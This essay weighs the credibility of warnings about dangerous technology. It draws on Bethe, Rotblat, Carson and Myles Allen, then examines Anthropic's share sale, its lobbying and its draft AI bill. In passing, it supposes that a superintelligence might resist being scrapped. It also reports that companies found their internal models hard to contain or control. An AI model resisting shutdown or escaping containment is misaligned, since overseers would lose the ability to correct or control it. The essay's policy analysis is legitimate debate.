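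Hans Bethe began working on the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1950. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he later explained that he had mainly hoped to prove it impossible, which would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer. In early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked almost certain to work. Bethe now thought the United States should have the bomb first, and as soon as possible.

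He gave his fullest explanation in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982), which he wrote in 1954 but could not publish until the government declassified it. He still considered the bomb "a calamity" and thought the United States should have explored an agreement with the Soviet Union not to develop it. But he wrote that "once one is engaged in a race, one clearly must endeavor to win ..."

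Bethe's argument for joining the race is weaker than it looks, because he thought the United States could tolerate losing it. In 1950 he had written that ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 he still thought the country could have coped if the Soviet Union alone had one.

Bethe seems to have felt this himself. The encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes him as saying in the 1960s that somebody else would have done the work, but that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". By 1983 he thought the bomb had been unnecessary. In the 1982 interview he found it plausible that Soviet scientists had worked out the design from the radioactive debris of an American test. If so, American scientists' effort to stay ahead had helped their rivals catch up.

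### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought Hitler might get an atomic bomb and that only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

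By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. They conceded their evidence was worthless but forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat later asked why others with the same motive had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral worries.

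Germany had practically given up on building a bomb by 1942, according to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, but fear of a German bomb kept driving the work for about two more years. The scientists had good reason to worry in 1939 and could not easily check Germany's progress. But the case for continuing because of a rival depends on accurate information about that rival, and people inside the project had little reason to look for evidence that would end it.

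Rotblat also kept to his condition for taking part, unlike Anthropic, which did not keep its promise to pause. But he had no investors or customers to lose. His departure did not slow the project. Forty years later, he was not sure that he would act differently if a similar danger arose.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Like Sakharov, Amodei fears an authoritarian rival and wants democracies to negotiate from strength. But Sakharov asked for parity, so that neither side would be tempted to attack, whereas Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead.

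Parity also protects only against dangers that come from people's choices. A Soviet leader might hold back from attacking for fear of American missiles. But if an American company lost control of a superintelligence, parity with China would make no difference. Sakharov's reasoning therefore applies to Amodei's fear of Chinese domination but not to his fear of losing control of AI.

A freeze would have left in place all of the world's nuclear weapons, about 50,000 at the end of 1980, so Sakharov could reasonably say that it didn't go far enough. A moratorium on superintelligence would prevent the dangerous technology from being built, so Bethe's choice in 1949 is a closer comparison. Building a superintelligence as a bargaining chip would also be far riskier than building a missile for that purpose, because a superintelligence might resist being scrapped. Sakharov preferred to bargain with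 a weapon that existed only as a plan, and that approach makes more sense for AI. The United States could offer not to build superintelligence if China made the same promise.

Only two governments had to agree to a nuclear freeze, and they owned the weapons. The United States and China might also be enough to start an AI treaty, but they would have to control private companies that profit from the technology, and later other countries. Nobody's income or medical care depended on more warheads, so a freeze would have sacrificed much less than a halt to AI would.

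The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in how easily violations can be detected. Bethe thought an agreement not to develop the hydrogen bomb would have needed no inspectors, because no country could trust such a complicated weapon without testing it, and other countries would detect the explosion immediately. A company can train and test an AI model inside an ordinary-looking data centre without anyone outside noticing.

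## What happens when a campaign cites scientists who reject its demand?

Sakharov and Bethe explained in detail which policies they supported. Scientists who give a famous warning often have less control over how people interpret it, because campaigners attach a demand to it and cite them as the authority. This happened to the climate scientist Myles Allen in 2018 and to four critics of language models in 2023. Rachel Carson's experience was a little different, because mostly her opponents claimed she wanted to ban every insecticide.

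### Carson and DDT

Carson was a marine biologist and best-selling writer. In June 1962, the New Yorker published articles drawn from *Silent Spring*, her forthcoming book about synthetic pesticides. According to The Pop History Dig, she called these chemicals "elixirs of death" and warned that they were killing wildlife and threatening human health. DDT, the best known of them, breaks down slowly and builds up in animals' fat, so birds that eat contaminated fish or worms can take in large doses.

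Carson did not ask for a general ban on insecticides in *Silent Spring*, writing that it was "not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used". She objected to their indiscriminate use by people who knew little about the harm they could do. She accepted that nobody responsible would ignore diseases spread by insects, but she feared that heavy spraying was breeding insects that DDT could not kill.

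*Reading Rachel Carson*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, grants that Carson made this disclaimer but objects that what she was against is much clearer than what she was for. The objection has some merit, since the disclaimer is very short and the poisonings fill most of the book. But her last chapter describes other ways to control insects, such as releasing sterilised males, and in 1963 she gave a Senate subcommittee a list of proposals, including that pesticides be sold only to people who could understand the hazards.

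The disclaimer did little to protect her. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at the pesticide maker American Cyanamid, told television viewers that following her teachings would return humanity to the Dark Ages.

Carson died in April 1964. Eight years later, after lawsuits by environmental groups, the US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT on crops. It made exceptions for public health and quarantine, and manufacturers could still produce DDT for export.

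Carson probably would have supported this order, though we can't know. In 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers recommended eliminating persistent pesticides as a long-term goal, and she praised their report. She had rejected the demand for a ban on all insecticides, but the 1972 order did not ban them all.

DDT was never banned worldwide, though later critics accused Carson of causing such a ban and, with it, millions of deaths from malaria. The American order had no force abroad, and the 2001 treaty that restricts DDT internationally makes an exception for controlling insects that carry disease. In 2006 the World Health Organization recommended spraying it inside houses. The organisation had given up its campaign to eradicate malaria in 1969, three years before the American order, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant. It is more plausible that DDT's bad reputation made some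 aid donors reluctant to pay for it, but Carson's book gave them no good reason to refuse.

### "Twelve years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, published a report on the effects of warming the world by 1.5°C above its pre-industrial temperature. According to the University of Oxford's *Twelve years to climate disaster?*, the page for a discussion with Allen, the report became famous through news stories that we had only twelve years to limit a climate catastrophe. Six months later Armitage (2019), a supporter of the British protest movement Extinction Rebellion, announced in *We have just 11 years to avert ecological and social disaster* that the movement hoped to close down central London the following week.

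Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the report, objected in April 2019 that people interpreted the slogan in two ways, both misleading (Allen, *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*).

The IPCC's best estimate was that the world had warmed by about 1°C and was warming by a little over 0.2°C a decade, which would take it to 1.5°C around 2040. The figures were uncertain, and the possible dates ranged from 2030 to about 2050. The world would reach 1.5°C in 2030 if warming had already reached 1.2°C and was continuing at 0.25°C a decade. On one reading, something terrible would happen that year, but Allen said that nothing special happens at 1.5°C. Every half degree does damage, and he doubted that another quarter of a degree would feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike from school.

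On the other reading, we had twelve years to act. In the IPCC's scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, global emissions fall by about half by 2030. To halve them by then, countries would have to start cutting at once. If they missed the date, it would not be too late to act, because later cuts would still prevent further warming.

In an essay the month before, *The Green New Deal* (Allen, 2019), Allen also imagined critics announcing in 2030 that the IPCC's doomsday forecast had been wrong by a factor of two. According to Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019), a Scientific American article that July made a similar point and added that the deadline scares people into feeling powerless.

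The slogan's date now looks more accurate than Allen expected. Climate scientists estimated that human-caused warming had reached about 1.36°C in 2024 and was rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5°C in about 2030. The slogan was still wrong about what the IPCC had found in 2018, and Allen's point that 1.5°C is not a cliff edge doesn't depend on when we reach it.

A blogger at Tax Research UK thought it bizarre that Allen had not mentioned tipping points, which are changes that continue by themselves once warming sets them off, such as the release of methane from frozen ground. This is a real omission, but nobody knows exactly where the tipping points are, so they are a reason to cut emissions quickly rather than to believe in a 2030 deadline.

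Extinction Rebellion's main target was for Britain to reach net zero even earlier, by 2025. Net zero is the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

| Who set the date | What should happen | Where | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC scenarios for 1.5°C | Carbon dioxide emissions fall by about half | World | 2030 |
| IPCC scenarios for 1.5°C | Carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero | World | About 2050 |
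| The slogan | We "save the planet" | World | 2030 |
| Extinction Rebellion | Greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero | Britain | 2025 |

Allen's *Green New Deal* essay explains why the world as a whole could not have met the 2025 date. In the fastest scenarios that any model of the global economy could produce, annual emissions fell by about 2 billion tonnes each year. At that rate, they would have fallen from 40 billion tonnes in 2019 to 28 billion in 2025, and reached zero in 2039 at the earliest. Reaching zero by 2025 would have required emissions to fall more than three times as fast.

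Britain is a rich country and could cut emissions faster than the world average, so the movement's target did not contradict the IPCC's findings, but the findings did not support it either. A commentary on Mongabay (2018), an environmental news site, defended Extinction Rebellion by pointing to the Second World War, when governments rationed food and factories switched to making planes and tanks. Economic models may well underestimate what a country could do if it mobilised as it would for a war. Allen admitted that nobody knew how fast emissions could fall, though he thought it would be brave to assume they could fall faster than in the models.

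His own proposal was also drastic. He suggested a law requiring the United States to cut its yearly fossil fuel emissions by a billion tonnes for every further tenth of a degree of warming. Those emissions were a little over 5 billion tonnes, so they would reach zero at about 1.5°C. With warming at 0.2 degrees a decade, this would take 25 years.

Allen supported the school strikes but wanted young people to be angry about something else, the cost of cleaning up emissions. At £200 a tonne, removing one year's global emissions from the air would cost £8 trillion. An average European emits about seven tonnes a year, so he suggested that teenagers ask each parent to put about £1,400 a year into a trust fund.

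He knew that people who wanted to dismiss climate change altogether would seize on his criticism. But if he had kept quiet, a claim he thought false would have continued to circulate under the IPCC's name. Physics World describes several other scientists who backed Extinction Rebellion after the 1.5°C report, so scientists could accept the same evidence and still disagree about what to demand.

### The authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

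Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) that large language models put together likely sequences of words without understanding them and pick up prejudices from their training text, and that training ever larger models harms the environment. According to Fortune (2023), the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team.

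In March 2023, the open letter that asked for a six-month pause cited this paper as one of 12 works showing that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Four experts whose work the letter cited soon expressed concern, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, replied on 31 March that the harms of AI are happening now and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms the statement describes: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, fake images and text spread prejudice and misinformation, and a few people gain too much power. The statement called for regulators to concentrate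 on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

They did agree with some of the letter's smaller requests, such as ways of marking AI-generated media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these requests, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from what companies were already doing. Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

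Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, answered that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This rule is reasonable, since a historian can cite a general's memoirs for the date of a battle without implying that the general agrees with the rest of the book. But the letter broke the rule, because the sentence in question was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, and the paper argued that language models do not understand anything.

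Unlike Amodei, who accepts the warning of extinction but rejects a halt, Bender and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" rejected the warning itself, which puts them with doubters such as Ball and Pinker. Later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

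They did not defend the companies' pace either. In their statement, they denied that the race to build larger models was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". People with these views could have supported a halt to large training runs to protect workers or save energy. They seem to have objected more to the letter's reasons for a pause than to the pause itself.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cited, took a middle position. She had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, and so worsen existing threats to humanity. A pause only on models beyond GPT-4 would not have covered the systems that worried her. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another cited researcher, stood by the letter, so it represented at least one of its sources correctly.

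### Who decides what a warning implies?

A scientist who discovers a danger has no special authority on the other premises that support a demand. Allen knew better than nearly anyone when the world was likely to reach 1.5°C. But how quickly Britain should give up gas boilers and cheap flights also depends on what people value and would put up with, and his vote on that counts the same as anyone else's.

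A campaign may cite a scientist who rejects its demand if it reports the scientist's claim accurately, argues for the remaining premises itself and doesn't imply that the scientist agrees. Supporters of a moratorium can quote Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% if they meet these requirements. Senator Sanders's office seems to have met them too when it quoted Amodei and Hassabis and included their conditions.

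*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., is the best-known account of how scientists should behave in such disputes. It illustrates four roles with the example of a visitor looking for dinner in an unfamiliar city. A "pure scientist" tells the visitor only about nutrition in general. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open. An "issue advocate" tries to persuade the visitor to eat at one restaurant. An "honest broker" describes the full range of restaurants and lets the visitor choose.

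Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists claim that the evidence requires the policy they prefer, but not to advocates who admit what they are doing. Allen had the same worry when he wrote that he was uncomfortable with the implication that "the science dictates" a very specific response to climate change. He was an open advocate himself, but mostly for a goal. He compared his bill to President Kennedy's promise to reach the moon, which set a destination and a deadline and left the method to others.

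Sometimes information is enough to settle what to do. If people in a building learn that a tornado is coming, they all go to the basement, because they all want to live and agree that the basement will protect them and that they lose nothing by going there. Pielke contrasts this with abortion, where people disagree about values and more facts won't resolve the disagreement. Someone who fears extinction from AI may think of it as a tornado, since nearly everyone wants to survive. Amodei and Soares both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about whether a halt is clearly the safer choice.

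Critics of Pielke object that nobody can set out every option. A broker who briefs Congress on AI has to decide whether a global moratorium is realistic enough to mention, which is already a political judgement. Pielke would give the job to committees whose members disagree with one another, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. Others object that neutrality can be irresponsible. If a researcher is convinced that one option will probably kill everyone, presenting it neutrally alongside the others would mislead people about what the researcher thinks. But a researcher can list the options and then say which is best, provided that the audience can tell the list from the recommendation.

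Scientists sometimes avoid advocacy because they fear losing the public's trust. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing Americans one of six statements from an invented climate scientist. Readers trusted him about as much when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations as when he only gave information. They trusted him less only when he called for more nuclear power stations. The specific policy seems to have affected their trust more than the advocacy itself.

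### When people dislike the remedy

A demand may also affect whether people believe the warning. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people deny a problem partly because they dislike the usual solution to it. This would be a mistake in reasoning, because the harm a halt would do (c) is not evidence of how likely extinction is without one (p).

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the researchers' main climate experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then considered a regulatory solution, such as a carbon tax, and others considered a free-market solution based on green technology. Only 22% of Republicans who considered regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who considered the free-market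 solution. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on which solution they considered.

Campbell and Kay also found the effect on the other side of politics. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If the climate experiment had 188 participants, and half were Republicans split evenly between the two solutions, each figure would come from 47 people. The true gap could then plausibly be anything from about 15 to 50 percentage points.

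Larger studies give the idea mixed support. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Republicans who believed in climate change were much more likely to support climate policies, but the belief could equally be the cause of the support. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, looked for a related kind of self-deception in 4,000 American adults. They gave some participants a selfish reason to play down climate change by letting them keep money they could otherwise give to a climate charity. They found no sign that this changed participants' beliefs, but they did not test whether political dislike would.

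*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with similar effects for both parties. The study measured different things from Campbell and Kay, but a 33-point effect would be extraordinary by comparison.

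If solution aversion applies to AI, people who hate the idea of a moratorium should tend to deny the danger. Trump fits this pattern, although he may have doubted the danger anyway. Hubinger and Amodei don't deny it. An opponent of a halt could still make a subtler version of the same mistake by accepting the danger but underestimating how much a halt would reduce it. Campbell and Kay measured belief in the problem, so we can't learn from their results how common that is.

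If naming a moratorium made a third of its opponents stop believing in the danger, campaigners would have a strong case for warning people first and leaving the policy until later, as the one-sentence statement of 2023 did. If it changes the minds of only two or three in a hundred, supporters lose little by naming it, and legislators are unlikely to pass a moratorium that nobody has asked for.

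## Do the warners' interests and conduct discredit their position?

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A moratorium would probably destroy much of that value, so Amodei and any colleagues who own shares have a strong financial reason to oppose one, whatever they think about the danger.

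### Hypocrisy and marketing

Supporters of a halt say that people who really believed the warning would stop building. In October, the newsletter Transformer published Bengio's advice that anyone who prioritises safety should leave the frontier AI companies. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

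Opponents of regulation say the warning is a sales pitch or a way to shut out rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 404 Media reported. Regulatory capture means that companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was making the case to stop open source (AI models that anyone can download and adapt) and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

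Karpf thinks Amodei fears the technology but builds it anyway, while Sacks thinks Anthropic stirs up fear to get rules that suit it. These criticisms conflict, because if the danger is invented, Anthropic is misleading people but not risking their lives.

Continuing to build AI is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own warning. A person who is sure that less careful people would take over the work might continue even if they put the risk of extinction at 50%. Anthropic gives this kind of reason in the document that sets out Claude's values, quoted in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. It says it is making "a calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. Anthropic may be wrong about that and still sincerely believe its warning.

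The marketing explanation is partly plausible, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive. But the warnings have also brought Anthropic trouble. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes this as the company's own warnings turned against it. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic also told potential investors about "existential risks to humanity". That is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

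Employees' private comments also seem to match the public warnings. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

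"Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, so it doesn't show how common the doubts are. But it would be strange to advertise a model by calling it too dangerous to sell.

### What a motive can show

A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Amodei's shares don't affect whether he is right that China would keep developing AI if democracies stopped. Other people can test that claim by examining Chinese chip production and what Chinese leaders have said.

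People's interests matter more when we have to take their word for something. Few people outside Anthropic can see how carefully it tests its models, and nobody can be sure that its leaders would stop if they lost confidence in their safeguards. The replaceability argument depends on claims about matters like these.

Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with a 10% risk of causing a disaster, or careless, with a 40% risk. Nearly every company says it is careful. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones say so, hearing it raises the chance that this company is careful only from 50% to 51%, and our estimate of its risk falls from 25% to 24.6%. Now suppose the company delays a profitable product for the sake of safety, which 60% of careful companies would do but only 10% of careless ones. The chance that it is careful rises to 86%, and our estimate of its risk falls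 to about 14%. If its rival's risk is 25%, the delay gives us a good reason to want the company in the lead, but its assurance alone gives us almost none.

The numbers are invented, but they show why we can judge Anthropic's caution better from its delay of its Mythos models than from any of Amodei's essays.

People can also be biased without being dishonest. Someone who has spent years building a company will find the arguments for keeping it open easier to believe. Its critics are subject to the same kind of bias. Palihapitiya makes his living from investing in technology, and campaign groups raise money by warning about it. We should check their claims about Anthropic's conduct too, rather than dismiss them.

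### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They write that it is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although it warns that such AI could escape human control and leave too much power in a few hands. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules.

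Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic tells investors recursive self-improvement is one of its main advantages, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers have widely different views and interests. Soares, Irving and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI want a halt. Pinker doubts the danger. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some signers, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, have their own AI businesses. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that comes to believe its own dominance is good for everyone.

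People with such different views could sign because the text contains no mention of extinction or call for a moratorium. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, but most know no more about Anthropic's internal practices than any other newspaper reader. The number of signatures therefore shows how widely people distrust the company but adds little to the evidence for the charges.

Anthropic could be safer than its competitors and still not be safe. The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute both signed, yet in July the institute's independent reviewers had given Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of nine AI companies. On existential safety they gave it a D+, and no company did better. An engineer choosing between employers might reasonably care most about the ranking, but a legislator deciding whether any of these companies should build superintelligence should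 care more about the D+.

Anthropic had already answered similar criticism after Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This may well be true, but it only compares Anthropic with other companies. Amodei responded to the charge about lobbying in much more detail on 7 December, in a post to a safety advocate who had accused the company of inconsistency.

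### Using the warnings in court

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen had responded to Coxon's resignation in September by pointing out that he was not the first researcher to leave the industry over safety.

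The warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that the danger is imaginary. But a judge who accepted every warning would still have to decide whether a halt would reduce the danger. The companies could reply with the race argument, because a California court can't stop Chinese developers.

The lawsuit also gives executives a reason to say less. If a frank warning can help shut down the company that gives it, lawyers will advise their clients to keep quiet, and the public will learn less about the danger. Executives who already want a halt have little to fear from this, but the plaintiffs needed warnings from the executives who don't want one.

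### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is better evidence of a company's sincerity than its decision to keep building, because a law would bind its American rivals too.

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Lansing writes that Anthropic publicly opposed it too, and contrasts this with the company's endorsement of a far weaker law the following year.

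Amodei gives a different account in his December post, which appears in full in Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He says the large companies hated the bill, and that it was almost certain to fail unless at least one of them stayed neutral. He says he spent hours a day for several weeks looking for a compromise. He wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and called the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support for the amended bill. He adds that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

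The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic declined to support the original bill in July 2024 and cautiously supported the amended one in August, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September. The veto supports Amodei's belief that the original bill had no chance, but weakening the bill didn't save it. Most of the work he describes took place in private, so outsiders have to rely heavily on his word for what was politically possible.

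SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. Amodei says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but the bill's sponsors weakened it so that another large company would at least stay neutral. He also says Anthropic played a key part in passing Illinois's AI law, the strongest in the country.

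The companies have also backed opposite sides in elections. Greg Brockman, who called for limits on AI's capabilities in November 2026, had earlier helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws. Anthropic funded opposition to it. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* found that the reassuring messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their "commercial conduct and legislative stance". The criticism did not include Anthropic, but the reviewers had collected their evidence by early June.

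In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess the leading companies, and both would override state laws on frontier AI. But the FRONTIER Act sets standards for the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. The draft would also let companies pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

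The draft would have made it difficult to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. State courts would have lost the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and thought it would probably make dangerous development harder to stop than it is now.

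The word "imminent" is a particular problem for anyone who shares Hubinger's fears, because a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% chance of something unprecedented is not an imminent risk. Yet a 1% chance of killing everyone within a year means 80 million expected deaths, more than a million times the draft's threshold of 50.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the draft's language on state laws and said it did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft can leave things out, but finds it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as a starting point. Amodei later took responsibility. He thought his team should not have made the text look like a complete bill or had it override so many state laws, and he admitted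 that he had not read it, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* also reports.

He still defended sending such decisions to court. He argued that an agency that can block any model never has to develop a rigorous process, so it may approve models too easily, and that an agency that has to justify itself to a judge is often stricter in practice. This is a sensible general point, and after the order against Fable 5, Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary decisions. But it doesn't justify having the court weigh the harm on only one side, or letting evaluators certify themselves.

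The draft also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush smaller competitors, because the draft's critics mainly complained that its rules were too weak. The law Amodei outlined in November also wouldn't apply to most start-ups. Palihapitiya's worry about open source is better founded, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so strict tests might prevent its release altogether.

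Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt practices it already has. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, objects that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own rules on everyone. A rule can benefit the company that suggests it and still be a good rule. Given the conflict of interest, legislators should write the law themselves, with advice from people who don't work for AI companies. Overall, Anthropic's lobbying looks considerably better than OpenAI's, but not as good as a reader of Amodei's essays would expect.

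### Tests of good faith

How far to trust someone who warns of extinction but opposes a halt depends partly on whether they say what would change their mind, support measures in proportion to the danger they describe, accept real sacrifices, and let outsiders check what they say. Someone who does all four could still be wrong, but they would have earned more trust on matters that only they can see.

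Amodei has changed his mind in public several times as the models became more dangerous. EconoTimes reports that in December he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined. But he has never named a level of risk at which Anthropic would stop. The *AI Safety Index* similarly criticizes the offers to pause from Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis because none specifies what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These offers are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them.

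The law he outlined in November would be a serious measure, but the October draft would not. He says Anthropic will support the November proposals in Congress and the states, so its lobbying in 2027 will be a fairer test of his commitment to them than anything he has written.

His record on sacrifice is mixed. Anthropic held back Mythos, and it lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its models, including for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But it did not delay the share sale. In early September, it told customers that its new models' safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This was an improvement with no loss of safety if the safeguards had become better at recognising harmless questions, but a concession to customers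 if Anthropic had simply made them more lenient. To tell which, we would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

Embedded evaluators could find that out, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. If Anthropic's employees earn five times as much as the evaluators at the next desk, he expects the evaluators to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Banks have supervisors on site because the government requires it, whereas Anthropic volunteered to host evaluators and could change its mind. Amodei wants a law that would require evaluators, which would stop Anthropic from backing out but wouldn't necessarily keep the evaluators independent.

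Hubinger candidly admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, which Fortune (2026) also reported. Employees seldom gain by criticising their employer's work, so this admission is more credible than praise would have been. But he did not say what would make him leave or which laws he would support, and these are large omissions for someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10%. We have good reason to believe him about the state of Anthropic's alignment research, but less reason to accept his judgement that the world is safer because he works there, since his career depends on that judgement.

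Bostrom, who has no AI company to defend, does best on the first and last questions. His paper shows which assumptions would make a long delay worthwhile, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. He recommends no particular policy, so there is no proposal to compare with the size of the danger. He gives up little by publishing his conclusions, but he would have given up just as little by publishing the opposite ones, so we can infer nothing from the lack of sacrifice. He does have a personal interest of a kind, since he is 53 and in his model older people gain more from an early launch. That would matter if he had asked readers to trust his intuition, but they can check the model themselves.

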